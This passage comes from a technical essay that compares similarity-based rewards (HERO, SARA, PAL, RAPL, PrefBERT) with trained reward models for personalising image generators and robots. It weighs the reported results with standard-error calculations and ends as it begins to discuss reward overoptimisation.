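This measure would at least fail safely on the mountain problem. If a user likes 0.1 and 0.9 but rejects 0.5, the preference centre is 0.5, and the disliked image is nearer to it than the liked ones are. Wang, Li and colleagues' program uses the centre only if the disliked images are at least 0.8 standard deviations farther from it than the liked ones. Otherwise it keeps trying values from the whole scale. HERO has no such test, so it uses its anchor even when the anchor separates good images from bad ones poorly.

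### How training repairs these faults, or hides them

The scores above assume that the embeddings stay fixed. With the green favourite as the training anchor, the triplet of green, snowy and muddled pictures has a loss of 0.71 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.21. Training therefore pulls the snowy picture towards the green one and pushes the muddled one away. The loss reaches zero if, for example, the snowy picture moves to (0.8, 0.6) and the muddled one to (0.3, 0.95).

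| Reward anchor after training | Green | Snowy | Muddled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Centroid of the good pictures | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Nearest good picture | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

With any of the three anchors, the good pictures now get higher rewards than the bad one. This is because the network has learned to ignore much of the difference between green and snowy scenery, which is right for an evaluator who has no preference between them. With the favourite as the anchor, the snowy picture still gets a lower reward, though she never said she liked it less.

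However, training around one anchor does not guarantee sensible scores from another. Suppose a batch has 20 good pictures. The favourite is at (1, 0), the other 19 are at (0.71, 0.71), and a bad picture is at (0.2, 0.98). Every good picture is at least 0.5 more similar to the favourite than the bad one is, so the training loss is zero. But the centroid lies close to the 19, so when similarity is measured from it, they score 1.00, the bad picture 0.81 and the favourite only 0.73. The evaluator's favourite gets a lower reward than a picture she rejected, and this error does not show up in the loss.

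Using the centroid as the anchor in training as well would remove this mismatch. For the nearest-good rule, the matching loss would require each good picture to be closer to some other good picture than to any bad one. This loss would push the muddled picture away from both kinds of mountain without merging the two kinds, but it needs at least two good pictures of each.

### HERO's test of the centroid

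Hiranaka and colleagues compared anchors in the same narcissus tests as the binary reward, with 200 test images for each version.

| Embedding | Reward anchor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion's own latents) | Centroid | 76% |
| Learned | Centroid | 82% |
| Learned | Favourite | 91% |

The step from 76% to 82% shows the effect of learning an embedding, and the step from 82% to 91% shows the effect of the anchor. Their standard errors are

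$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{200} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{200}} \approx 0.041 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{200} + \frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{200}} \approx 0.034,$$

so the first gap is about 1.5 standard errors and the second about 2.7. If two models were equally good, a gap of the first size or larger would turn up about one time in seven, and one of the second size about one time in 130. The anchor therefore has better support than the embedding.

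As with the binary comparison, these calculations leave out variation between training runs. If success rates varied from run to run with a standard deviation of just five points, the second gap would be little more than one standard error.

The 76% is also weak evidence that Stable Diffusion's own latents contain anything useful about quality, because the centroid is the average of the pictures labelled good. Suppose the latents contained no information about quality and any two different pictures had a similarity of 0. With 20 good pictures, each good one would still have a similarity of 0.22 to the centroid, because it makes up a twentieth of the average, while each bad one would have a similarity of 0. After normalisation, this score would be the same as a binary reward. Real latents from one prompt resemble each other to varying degrees, so the score would separate good pictures from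 bad ones less cleanly, which would fit a result close to the binary reward's 78%.

Hiranaka and colleagues did not test the favourite as an anchor in the raw latents because, they explain, the good images do not cluster around it without training, which makes the score impractical. This is plausible, and the mountain example shows the same problem. But it means they measured the embedding's benefit only with the centroid. With the favourite as anchor, the embedding may add much more than six points, and the whole method may depend on it.

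The centroid test also covers only one of the anchor's two uses. Hiranaka and colleagues describe a change to the reward, so the embedding was presumably still trained around the favourite. If the good images had been spread evenly around the favourite, the two rewards would have been almost the same. For example, if 19 good images each have a similarity of 0.9 to the favourite and differ from it in unrelated ways, the centroid gives the favourite 0.99 and the others 0.91, instead of 1 and 0.9. Such small differences could hardly produce a nine-point gap, so either the good images were spread unevenly around the favourite, as in the example with 20 pictures, or much of the gap was luck.

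There are also reasons to expect the favourite to do better on this prompt. The evaluator required a reflection that contained everything in the scene and nothing else. Her favourite very probably met that condition, while some pictures she approved in half a second may not have. The favourite is also a real picture, while an average of many embeddings may not correspond to any possible picture. But the success rate can't show the favourite's main weakness, because a model that draws only one kind of good picture can still reach 100%.

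A fuller test would train the embedding around each anchor, compute rewards from each anchor, and repeat every combination several times. It should include a prompt like the mountains one, where the evaluator marks two kinds of picture as good, and count how many of each kind the final model produces.

### SARA: an anchor learned from the whole preferred set

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, measure similarity from a summary of all the preferred examples instead of from the favourite. Their method, SARA, trains simulated robots to hop, walk and do kitchen tasks, using 100 to 500 labelled pairs of short recordings for each task.

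1. The program splits up the pairs and puts the preferred recordings in one set and the rejected ones in another. If the labeller had no preference, both recordings go into both sets.
2. A first network turns each recording into a vector.
3. The program divides each set at random into two groups, and a second network turns each group into a vector of 16 numbers. Training makes the vectors of the two preferred groups similar to each other and different from those of the rejected groups. The program reshuffles the groups throughout training.
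4. The trained network encodes the whole preferred set as one vector, $z_p$, which then stays fixed.
5. The reward at each moment is $\cos(z_t, z_p)$, where $z_t$ encodes the robot's behaviour up to time $t$.

The reshuffling is meant to protect against wrong labels. A mislabelled recording is grouped with different recordings each time, so the network has to rely on patterns that most of the set shares. Rajaram and colleagues tested this by flipping 20% of the labels that marked a preference. The table shows their normalised scores, averaged over six tasks with eight runs per task.

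| Method | Original labels | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| SARA | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 76.8 | 67.0 |
| The same, dropping the labels that fit worst | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| Direct training without a reward model | 69.5 | 55.3 |

SARA and the ordinary reward model scored about the same with the original labels. When the labels were flipped, the reward model's score fell by almost ten points, while SARA's hardly fell.

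Rajaram and colleagues report that, with flipped labels, SARA improved on the other methods by an average of 31%. The improvement was 62% over direct training, 19% over the ordinary reward model and 11% over the reward model that drops suspicious labels. The last comparison is the fairest, since that method was also designed for noisy labels. The scores also varied widely. On one hopping task with the original labels, SARA averaged 80 points with a standard deviation of 48. On two tasks in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, most of the methods performed similarly.

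A map of the learned vectors for one hopping task suggests why wrong labels did so little damage. Some recordings that people had marked as preferred lay far from the anchor, so they received low scores despite their labels, and their true rewards were also low. HERO's scoring can also give a low score to a good image that looks unlike the favourite. A low score may correct a mistake or overrule a minority taste, depending on why the example is unusual, and similarity alone can't distinguish the two.

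SARA also provides a test of subtraction. Rajaram and colleagues tried the reward

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p) - \alpha \cos(z_t, z_n),$$

where $z_n$ summarises the rejected set. They found that $\alpha = 0$, which means no subtraction, worked best in all their experiments. Contrastive training had already pushed the two sets apart, so subtracting the rejected set probably added little information. This counts against Rocchio's subtraction when the embedding has trained on the same labels, but not when the embedding is fixed.

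These results are less direct evidence for using a learned summary as the anchor than HERO's test is for using the favourite, because SARA differs from its competitors in its network and loss as well as its anchor. Rajaram and colleagues do not compare $z_p$ with a plain average of the preferred vectors or with a single best recording. Expert labellers also judged the recordings by set criteria, so the preferred sets may have contained only one broad kind of good behaviour.

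### The ideal point: an anchor that nobody has seen

A favourite is only the best picture in its batch, and the evaluator may have something better in mind. The psychologist Clyde Coombs built a model of preference on this idea, in which each person has an ideal point in the space of options and prefers whichever option is closer to it. If the options lie along a line, folding the line at a person's ideal point puts them in her order of preference. Coombs's method, which he called unfolding, works backwards from many people's rankings to the line. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that political scientists have long used ideal points to describe how people's preferences differ.

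Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, bring the model to reward learning. In their notation, adapted slightly, the probability that a person with ideal point $a$ prefers output $i$ to output $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = h\left(\lVert e_j - a \rVert^2 - \lVert e_i - a \rVert^2\right),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function with $h(0) = 1/2$. If all the vectors have length 1, the difference in brackets equals $2\cos(e_i, a) - 2\cos(e_j, a)$. With a logistic $h$, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of $2\cos(e, a)$. HERO's score is therefore a Bradley-Terry reward, up to a scale factor, in which the program sets the ideal point equal to the favourite instead of fitting it to the comparisons.

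One batch cannot determine the ideal point. In the example batch of 64, each of the 899 comparisons shows only which side of a plane the ideal point is on. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 899 such planes still leave a very large region where it could be. The favourite is a reasonable guess within that region, but so are many other points.

PAL reduces the number of unknowns by pooling data from many people. All users share one learned embedding and $K$ prototype ideal points $p_1, \dots, p_K$, and each user's own ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes:

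$$a^{(u)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(u)} p_k, \qquad w_k^{(u)} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(u)} = 1.$$

The program learns the embedding and the prototypes from all users' comparisons. For a new user, it keeps both fixed and fits only the $K$ weights, which takes far fewer answers than fitting thousands of coordinates. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) replaces the stored weights with a network that predicts them, so the model can serve users who have given no labels.

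In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt, and the reward is the cosine between that point and the output's embedding. The printed formula has a sign error like HERO's and gives the higher probability to the output less similar to the ideal point. The error is harmless here because the program learns the ideal point and can learn its opposite instead. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) implements PAL with the expected sign, so that a higher dot product means a better answer.

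Chen and colleagues tested this second version on Pick-a-Pic, the public dataset of image choices behind PickScore. They trained a two-layer network on frozen CLIP features, which requires only one consumer graphics card. The network predicted 71.1% of held-out choices, against 71.9% for PickScore. On newer choices that were in neither model's training data, it predicted 70.0%, against 68.0% for PickScore. An anchor fitted to many comparisons can therefore predict choices about as well as an ordinary reward model.

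The evidence for giving different people different anchors is weaker. Chen and colleagues created disagreement artificially by adding colour filters to images so that two groups of simulated users preferred different colours. PAL then predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with one shared preference. But on real judgements of text summaries, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. They attribute the lack of improvement to the strict instructions that labellers receive, which leave little room for personal taste. In Pick-a-Pic's training data, for example, different people who judged the same pair of images agreed 94% of the time. Their simulations also showed that extra prototypes can lower accuracy if each user supplies too few comparisons.

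PAL's mixture describes people who differ from one another, but it does not easily describe one person who likes two different things. If the prototypes are green mountains at (1, 0) and snowy ones at (0, 1), a user with equal weights gets an ideal point of (0.5, 0.5). That is 0.28 away from the muddled picture and 0.71 away from each good one, so the centroid's fault returns. Fitting the point more carefully may not help. If a bad output $m$ lies exactly midway between two good ones, $u$ and $v$, then for any ideal point $a$

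$$\lVert m - a \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - a \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - a \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert u - v \rVert^2.$$

The bad output is always closer to $a$ than at least one of the good ones, so ranking by distance to a single ideal point cannot place both good outputs above it. Fixing this requires a different embedding or more than one anchor for the same person.

### A poor favourite, and an anchor that moves

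The favourite is chosen with a single click, so a mistake affects it more than it would affect an average. Suppose 19 good pictures lie at (1, 0) and the evaluator accidentally marks a bad one, at (0, 1), as good. The centroid moves by only three degrees. Measured from it, the good pictures score almost 1 and the bad one scores 0.05, which corrects most of the error. If she accidentally picks the bad picture as her favourite, it scores 1 and the 19 good pictures score 0 until training pulls them towards it. After training, the good pictures should again rank above the rejected ones, but the bad picture keeps the highest reward. With HERO's usual settings, it also supplies the starting noise for about half of the next batch.

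An idiosyncratic favourite is harder to judge. The evaluator who kept choosing snowy mountains got a model that draws snow even though the prompt did not mention it, which is what personalisation should do. But a favourite picked for one striking detail can mislead the network. To guard against this, Wang, Li and colleagues told their 15 participants to choose images that matched their whole intention rather than a single appealing detail, and to keep their preferences stable during a session. HERO's evaluators could follow the same advice with no extra effort.

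HERO limits the damage from a bad anchor by choosing a new one for each batch. This also lets the anchor improve, since later batches should contain better pictures than the first. SARA's anchor stays fixed, which makes its scores comparable over time but ties them to the recordings that people judged at the start.

A changing anchor also causes problems when the evaluator likes two kinds of picture. Suppose her favourite is green in one batch and snowy in the next, and the embedding has not yet adapted. The green picture gets advantages of +1.03 and −1.36, and the snowy one gets the same two in reverse order. Each good picture averages −0.17, which is less than the bad, muddled picture's +0.33 in both batches. Alternating between two favourites has much the same effect as using their centroid. Training the embedding works against this, because both batches pull the green and snowy pictures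 together.

HERO could also keep its earlier favourites. By the eighth batch the program has eight of them, and it could pass their stored latents through the current network and score each new picture by its similarity to the nearest one:

$$r(x) = \max_{s \leq t} \cos\left(e, e_*^{(s)}\right),$$

where $e_*^{(s)}$ is the embedding of the favourite from batch $s$. Green and snowy pictures would then both have a nearby anchor, whichever kind the evaluator picked last. The first few favourites would have to drop out as the model improves, because a picture that was the best of a poor batch may be one that she would now reject.

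## Similarity scores and trained reward models compared

An engineer who wants images of blue roses could skip labelling and download a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of other people's choices. If she has already labelled a few hundred images, she also needs to know whether to use them for similarity scores or to train a small reward model. Showing that similarity scores beat the downloaded model wouldn't settle this, because a small reward model trained on her labels might have done just as well. Experiments with images mainly address the choice between using her own labels and downloading a model, while experiments with robots compare the two methods on the same few labels.

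### HERO against PickScore

Hiranaka and colleagues compared HERO with PickScore, which was trained on 584,000 image pairs. They used PickScore's scores as the reward for DDPO and trained for 50 rounds instead of HERO's eight. If each round used 64 images, as in HERO, PickScore would have scored 3,200 images per prompt, while HERO's evaluator labelled 512.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation across three runs where the paper reports one.

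| Method | Evaluator's input | Blue rose | Black cat | Narcissus | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | none | 35.4 ± 2.0 | 42.2 ± 9.2 | 40.6 ± 7.7 | 41.2 ± 6.3 |
| The same, with a prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | none | 47.9 ± 3.0 | 36.5 ± 13.4 | 27.6 ± 4.1 | 93.8 ± 2.2 |
| DreamBooth | 4 favourites | 47.9 ± 8.5 | 45.3 ± 14.2 | 85.4 ± 9.2 | 92.2 ± 5.9 |
| DDPO with PickScore | none | 71.0 | 55.5 | 61.5 | 37.5 |
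| HERO | 512 labels and 8 favourites | 80.7 ± 11.5 | 75.0 ± 13.0 | 91.2 ± 0.7 | 99.5 ± 0.7 |

HERO did best on all four prompts, and Hiranaka and colleagues write that the trend was consistent across the three evaluators. Each evaluator gave the feedback for one run of every prompt and then judged the final images from the methods in that run. This suits a method meant to satisfy one person, but the paper doesn't mention hiding which method made which image. The standard deviations mix differences between people with differences between training runs.

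PickScore's figures come from 200 images per prompt, apparently from a single run. On the blue rose, HERO leads by 9.7 points. The standard error is about 6.6 points for HERO's average (11.5/√3) and 3.2 for PickScore's rate, or 7.4 combined, so the lead is only 1.3 standard errors and could be due to chance. On the black cat, the lead is about 2.4 standard errors. The gaps of 30 points on the narcissus and 62 on the mountains are much too large to be due to chance.

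Without any labels for the task, PickScore doubled the success rate on the blue rose prompt and raised it by 13 points on the black cat and 21 on the narcissus. These gains may be enough for an engineer with many such prompts and no time to label.

### Four favourite pictures, or a better prompt

DreamBooth used only the evaluator's four favourite pictures from the first batch, and taught the generator to link them to an invented word followed by "cat". The training also included 100 generated pictures of ordinary cats, so that the generator would not forget how to draw them. The final images were generated from the same short phrase, which doesn't mention a cardboard box, so the box had to come from the four pictures.

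DreamBooth, trained on four favourite pictures, beat DDPO with PickScore, a reward model trained on 584,000 general comparisons, by 55 points on the mountains and 24 on the narcissus. DDPO with PickScore won by 23 points on the rose and 10 on the cat. On the hand task, DreamBooth reached 28%, compared with 34.2% for HERO and 11.9% for the original model. DreamBooth thus achieved about 70% of HERO's gain using four favourites, while HERO used 1,152 labels from its evaluator.

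DreamBooth's results also depended heavily on wording. On the narcissus, eight combinations of training and test phrases gave success rates from 43% to 96%. Hiranaka and colleagues report this test for only one prompt, and they acknowledge that more tuning might help. DreamBooth's low scores on the rose and the cat may therefore understate what it can do.

Rewriting the prompt required no labels. GPT-4 expanded each prompt into a detailed description, which alone raised success on the mountains to 93.8% but lowered it on the cat, the narcissus and the hands. Trying this takes a minute, so it makes sense to do it before labelling anything.

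### Why PickScore failed on the train window

With PickScore as the reward, the success rate on "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window" fell from 41.2% to 37.5%. The drop is less than one standard error, so the safer conclusion is that 50 rounds of training achieved nothing, rather than that they did harm. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that the task conflicts with the general taste PickScore learned, because people usually prefer a landscape with no window in it.

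They didn't test this explanation, and there is at least one other. PickScore scores an image together with its prompt, and this prompt mentions a train. But the evaluators rejected images that showed the body of the train the viewer is supposed to be looking out from. A score that rewards images for matching the word "train" might favour those images.

If either explanation is right, PickScore often ranks rejected images above approved ones. One could check this with the labels from HERO's own runs by counting how often, within each batch, PickScore scores an approved image higher than a rejected one. A rate well below 50% would mean that PickScore's ranking conflicts with the evaluator's, and a rate near 50% would mean that its scores carry no useful information about the task.

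Some evidence supports the milder possibility. Hiranaka and colleagues also scored HERO's images with ImageReward, another general model of human preferences. Its scores stayed roughly level during training, while the success rates about doubled. A reward that hardly changes as success doubles would give a training algorithm little guidance. But this result covers the tasks in general, and ImageReward may score train windows differently than PickScore does.

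The train window may also have been hard for reasons unrelated to how PickScore scores images. Framing a landscape with a window requires the right layout, which HERO can achieve by reusing the starting noise of good images. DDPO with PickScore presumably started from ordinary noise. Hiranaka and colleagues used HERO's training settings except for the number of rounds, so if this run also rewarded only the last few denoising steps, it had no comparable way to improve the layout.

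A fairer test would replace the evaluator with PickScore and leave the rest of HERO unchanged. PickScore's top image in each batch would serve as the favourite, and the top third, for example, would count as good. The difference from ordinary HERO would measure the value of the evaluator's own judgements. The PickScore version should also run for longer, since its labels need no human effort. Black and colleagues used tens of thousands of images, about ten times as many as PickScore scored here.

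Even that test couldn't show whether labels are better used to compute similarity scores than to train a reward model, because PickScore wasn't trained on the labels for the task.

### RAPL: ranking three videos

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, gave the same labels to both methods. Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), is for robots that learn from camera images. A person ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst. RAPL takes the best video $i$ as the anchor and assumes that the runner-up $j$ is more like it than the worst video $k$ is. HERO builds its triplets the same way.

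RAPL replaces HERO's margin with a probability. If $d$ is the distance between two videos in the embedding, the probability of this ranking is

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}} = \sigma\left(d(i,k) - d(i,j)\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the negative distance to the anchor as the score. Training adjusts the embedding to make the recorded rankings more probable. Like HERO, the method assumes that good outputs resemble each other.

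An image has one embedding, but a video has one for each frame, and two robots may do the same thing at different speeds. Tian and colleagues therefore measure distance by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one collection of points into another. Each of the $T$ frames in a video gets a weight of $1/T$. A transport plan $\mu$ specifies how much of the weight of frame $t$ in one video goes to frame $t'$ in the other, and moving weight costs more when the frames are less alike. With $e_t$ and $e'_{t'}$ for the frames' embeddings and $c$ for the cost, such as cosine distance, the distance between the videos is

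$$d = \min_{\mu} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{t'=1}^{T} c(e_t, e'_{t'})\, \mu_{t,t'},$$

where each row and each column of $\mu$ must add up to $1/T$.

For example, suppose a demonstration has two frames, one with an object at its starting place and one with the object at the goal. Robot A moves the object to the goal and robot B does nothing. The table shows possible costs.

| Robot's frame | Cost to "start" | Cost to "goal" |
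|---|---|---|
| A, first frame | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A, last frame | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B, first frame | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B, last frame | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For robot A, the plan with the lowest average distance matches the first frame with the first and the last with the last, giving (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. For robot B, every plan gives (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5, because half of the weight has to go to the goal frame. If the program instead compared each frame with its nearest match, robot B, which does nothing, would have a distance of 0.1 and would score better than robot A.

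With the demonstration as the anchor, the model ranks A above B with probability σ(0.5 − 0.15) = 0.59. If the cost is cosine distance, which can't exceed 2, this probability can't rise above 0.88. Every triplet therefore keeps changing the embedding during training, whereas HERO's loss is zero for any triplet that meets the margin.

Once the embedding has trained, RAPL rewards the robot for matching a video of preferred behaviour:

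$$r_t = -\sum_{t'=1}^{T} c(e_t, e^+_{t'})\, \mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

Here $e^+$ stands for the frames of the preferred video and $\mu^*$ is the optimal transport plan. In the simulated tests, the program had ten expert demonstrations and used whichever was closest to the robot's latest attempt. This is the nearest-good rule for choosing an anchor, applied to videos. One drawback is that optimal transport ignores frame order, so an attempt played backwards would earn the same total reward.

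### The same 150 rankings for both methods

The direct reward model in these tests predicted a scalar reward from each camera image. It used the same 150 ranked triplets and pretrained image network as RAPL, and both methods trained only the network's last layer. In RAPL, this layer maps 512 features to 32 numbers and has about 16,000 weights, compared with about 28 million in HERO's network. Reinforcement learning then trained a simulated robot on each reward. The robots received the exact positions of all objects as input, so that differences in performance would come from the reward.

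A program did the ranking, using a known formula for the true reward. In one task, the formula penalised the distance from two objects to the goal and the distance between them, so it favoured pushing them together. The program's rankings had none of the inconsistency that arises when a person loses concentration or changes their mind.

In two simple two-dimensional tasks, RAPL succeeded about 80% of the time at pushing an object around a forbidden zone and about 60% of the time at pushing objects together. Training on the true reward gave about the same results. RAPL did better than the direct model, which Tian and colleagues call a competitive baseline in these tasks.

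The difference was much larger with a simulated robot arm. RAPL reached about 70% at pushing two objects together and about 65% on a cluttered table where colour was a distraction. The direct model reached no more than about 10% on either task. Its reward still had a rank correlation with the true reward of 0.38 on the first task and 0.26 on the second, compared with 0.59 and 0.61 for RAPL. Tian and colleagues also mapped which parts of the picture affected the embeddings most. For the direct model, these included the robot arm and the background, while for RAPL they were mainly the objects and the goal.

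The ten demonstrations complicate this result, because only RAPL's reward used them. RAPL could compare each frame with an example of success, while the direct model had to learn which frames deserved credit from rankings of whole videos.

Tian and colleagues also ran optimal transport with several general-purpose embeddings that had not learned from the rankings, and none reached much more than 10%. RAPL therefore needed the rankings as well as the demonstrations. But this doesn't show that the direct model would have failed with the same demonstrations, since it could have learned from them too, by treating each one as better than the ordinary videos in the triplets.

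Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* and reported success rates for smaller sets of rankings on the first robot-arm task.

| Ranked triplets | RAPL | Direct reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45% | not reported |
| 50 | 58% | not reported |
| 100 | 65% | not reported |
| 150 | 70% | at most about 10% |
| 300 | not reported | higher, but the figure is unclear |

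Twenty-five rankings of three videos contain at most 65 bits, about as much as one of HERO's batches, so 45% is an impressive result. However, the table compares the two methods only at 150 triplets, so it can't show when the direct model would catch up.

The result for 300 triplets is hard to interpret. Both papers state that RAPL, using half the data, outperformed the direct model "by 75%". This can't mean 75 percentage points, because RAPL succeeded only about 70% of the time. If it means that RAPL's success rate was 75% higher than the direct model's, the direct model reached about 40%. That is at least four times its earlier rate, yet the papers describe its improvement as slight. If the direct model did reach 40%, doubling its labels removed half of RAPL's lead.

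A sign error in the 2024 paper could also mislead anyone reimplementing RAPL. The paper defines the distance between videos with a minus sign in front of the cost, which would make the ranking more probable when the runner-up is less like the best video. The reward formula has the correct sign.

### Twenty rankings from a person

The 2024 paper also includes tests on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a cup by its handle, put a fork in a bowl without touching the tines, and lift a bag of crisps by the edge. Tian and colleagues trained a policy for each task on 100 demonstrations that mixed good and bad habits. A person then ranked 20 sets of videos of the resulting behaviour.

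These rankings trained the reward, which automatically labelled 200 more. The policy then learned from those 200 through DPO. Rankings take much longer to collect here than with images. Tian and colleagues estimate that 200 human rankings for one task take about a day, whereas HERO's evaluator gives 512 labels in five minutes.

The table shows how often the final behaviour satisfied the person, over 15 trials per task.

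| Source of the rankings used in training | Cup | Fork | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Direct reward model, from 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Direct reward model, from 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 100 human rankings, used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

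With 20 rankings each, RAPL leads the direct model by 40 points, or about four standard errors if the 45 trials are pooled. This is the best evidence that similarity can make better use of very few labels, and it comes from a real person's judgements. With 60 rankings, the direct model came within 17 points of RAPL, or about 1.6 standard errors, so RAPL's advantage seems to shrink quickly as labels accumulate.

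The paper's claim that RAPL needs a fifth as much human data rests on the last row of the table. RAPL's 20 rankings did as well on average as 100 that people made by hand, although they did worse on the fork. But the 100 rankings trained the policy directly, without a reward model to generate more. Tian and colleagues compared RAPL with a reward model trained on 60 rankings, not 100, so the experiment doesn't show that RAPL is five times as efficient as a reward model. It suggests that RAPL needs at most a third as many rankings on these tasks.

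SARA showed no such advantage in other robot experiments. With a few hundred labelled pairs per task, it scored about the same as a Bradley-Terry model unless some of the labels were wrong. SARA learned from compact records of the robot's movements, while RAPL had to find the relevant objects in camera images. Similarity scores may therefore help most when the raw input contains many irrelevant details and there are too few labels to rule them out. HERO also fits that description, but its network takes Stable Diffusion's latents as input and has far more weights to train than RAPL's single layer.

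### Similarity to a reference answer in text

Language models offer a different test, because many questions come with a reference answer that can serve as the anchor. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared four rewards for long answers. (They are not the Li and colleagues who trained heads on frozen features or those who developed ArenaPO.)

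Two of the rewards, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, are similarity scores that were not trained on ratings of answers. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, and BERTScore compares the two texts' embeddings.

The third reward is a conventional reward model with about three billion parameters, which learned from 80,000 preference pairs and doesn't see the reference. The fourth, PrefBERT, has 150 million parameters and learned from about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5. It reads the reference and the answer together and predicts the rating $s$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

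$$\hat r = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\hat r_i - \frac{s_i - 1}{4}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the network's embedding of the combined text. PrefBERT is therefore a trained reward model that takes an anchor as input.

Li, Chang and colleagues used each reward to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. GPT-4 and four of the researchers then rated the answers, with the models' names hidden from the researchers. The table shows the share of answers rated 4 or 5.

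| Reward | GPT-4's ratings | Human ratings | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |
| Conventional reward model | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |

Plain similarity scores achieved little. GPT-4 rated the answers worse, and human ratings improved by only four points, which could easily be chance. For a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-4's ratings fell from 38.9% to 8.8% with ROUGE-L and to 6.5% with BERTScore. A bad answer may share more words with a good answer than another good answer does.

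The low quality of some references probably added to the problem. Many came from casual answers on Reddit, and a model that learned to imitate the references directly got the lowest human ratings. HERO's anchor is less likely to be poor, because an evaluator has just chosen it as the best of a batch.

GPT-4 rated the conventional reward model's results highest, but people rated them below the original model's. The human ratings are the better guide for this comparison. The conventional reward model's answers were nearly three times as long as PrefBERT's, and the human raters found them wordy. Li, Chang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favours length.

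These results are less precise than the table suggests, though. The researchers describe rating answers to 150 prompts, but several of the percentages are exact fractions of 82, so the results may cover only 82 prompts. If so, PrefBERT's 13-point gain over the original model is about 1.7 standard errors. PrefBERT's overall figure of 51.0% is also lower than its figures for each of the three sets of questions (60%, 55% and 55%), which is impossible for an average, so the correct figure is probably higher.

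The reference may not explain PrefBERT's success, because PrefBERT also differed from the conventional model in its size, its training data and its use of ratings instead of comparisons. Training PrefBERT again on the same ratings without the reference would isolate the reference's effect.

The design could carry over to images. A small network could take the favourite and another image from the batch, and predict whether the evaluator marked the other image good. This would keep the favourite as a reference point, as in HERO, without assuming that images closer to it are always better.

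### The missing experiment

Hiranaka and colleagues did not train a scalar reward model on HERO's 512 labels. Training one would show whether HERO's results depend on similarity scores or would follow from any reasonable use of the same labels. The comparison should keep the starting noise, DDPO settings and evaluator the same and change only the network that produces the rewards. That network could train on the sum of the classifier and best-of-set losses.

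There are three versions worth testing:

1. The scalar model trains on the current batch and scores that batch, as HERO's network does.
2. It trains on all batches so far. By the eighth round it would have 512 labels to learn from, and its scores would keep the same meaning from batch to batch, which HERO's similarities don't.
3. It also scores extra images that the evaluator hasn't seen, so that each round of training can use several hundred images instead of 64.

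In the one-batch version, a large network could fit the good-or-bad marks almost perfectly. Its predicted probabilities would then be close to 1 and 0, so the result should be close to the 78% that HERO achieved with binary rewards on the narcissus, perhaps with some benefit from the favourite. A small head on frozen image features would be a better candidate, because it couldn't memorise the marks.

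The version with extra images may fail because 512 labels is very few for judging unlabelled images. If it worked, one evaluator's five minutes of clicking could support much longer training, which would weaken the main reason for using HERO.

Each version should also run with 64, 128 and 256 labels, because RAPL's results suggest that the better method may depend on the number of labels. If runs vary as much as HERO's did on the blue rose, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points, detecting a ten-point difference at two standard errors takes about 11 runs per method. Each run needs just under five minutes of labelling, so comparing HERO with one scalar model on one prompt would take an evaluator less than two hours.

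## What happens under continued optimisation and on new prompts

HERO's runs ended after eight or nine batches. An engineer with a reward model can train for far longer, because the extra scores require no new labels. But the generator changes with every update, so a fixed reward model's scores may stop matching what people want.

### How a fixed score goes wrong

A reward model's score $\hat r$ is only an estimate. Training moves the generator towards images that score too high as readily as towards images that are good. Suppose an engineer maximises the score, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the original model. The best generator under this objective is

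$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{\hat r(x,c)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose 1% of the original model's images have garish colours. People like these images no more than the others, but the reward model gives them 2 points and all others 0.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Garish images | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 7% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 1.94 |

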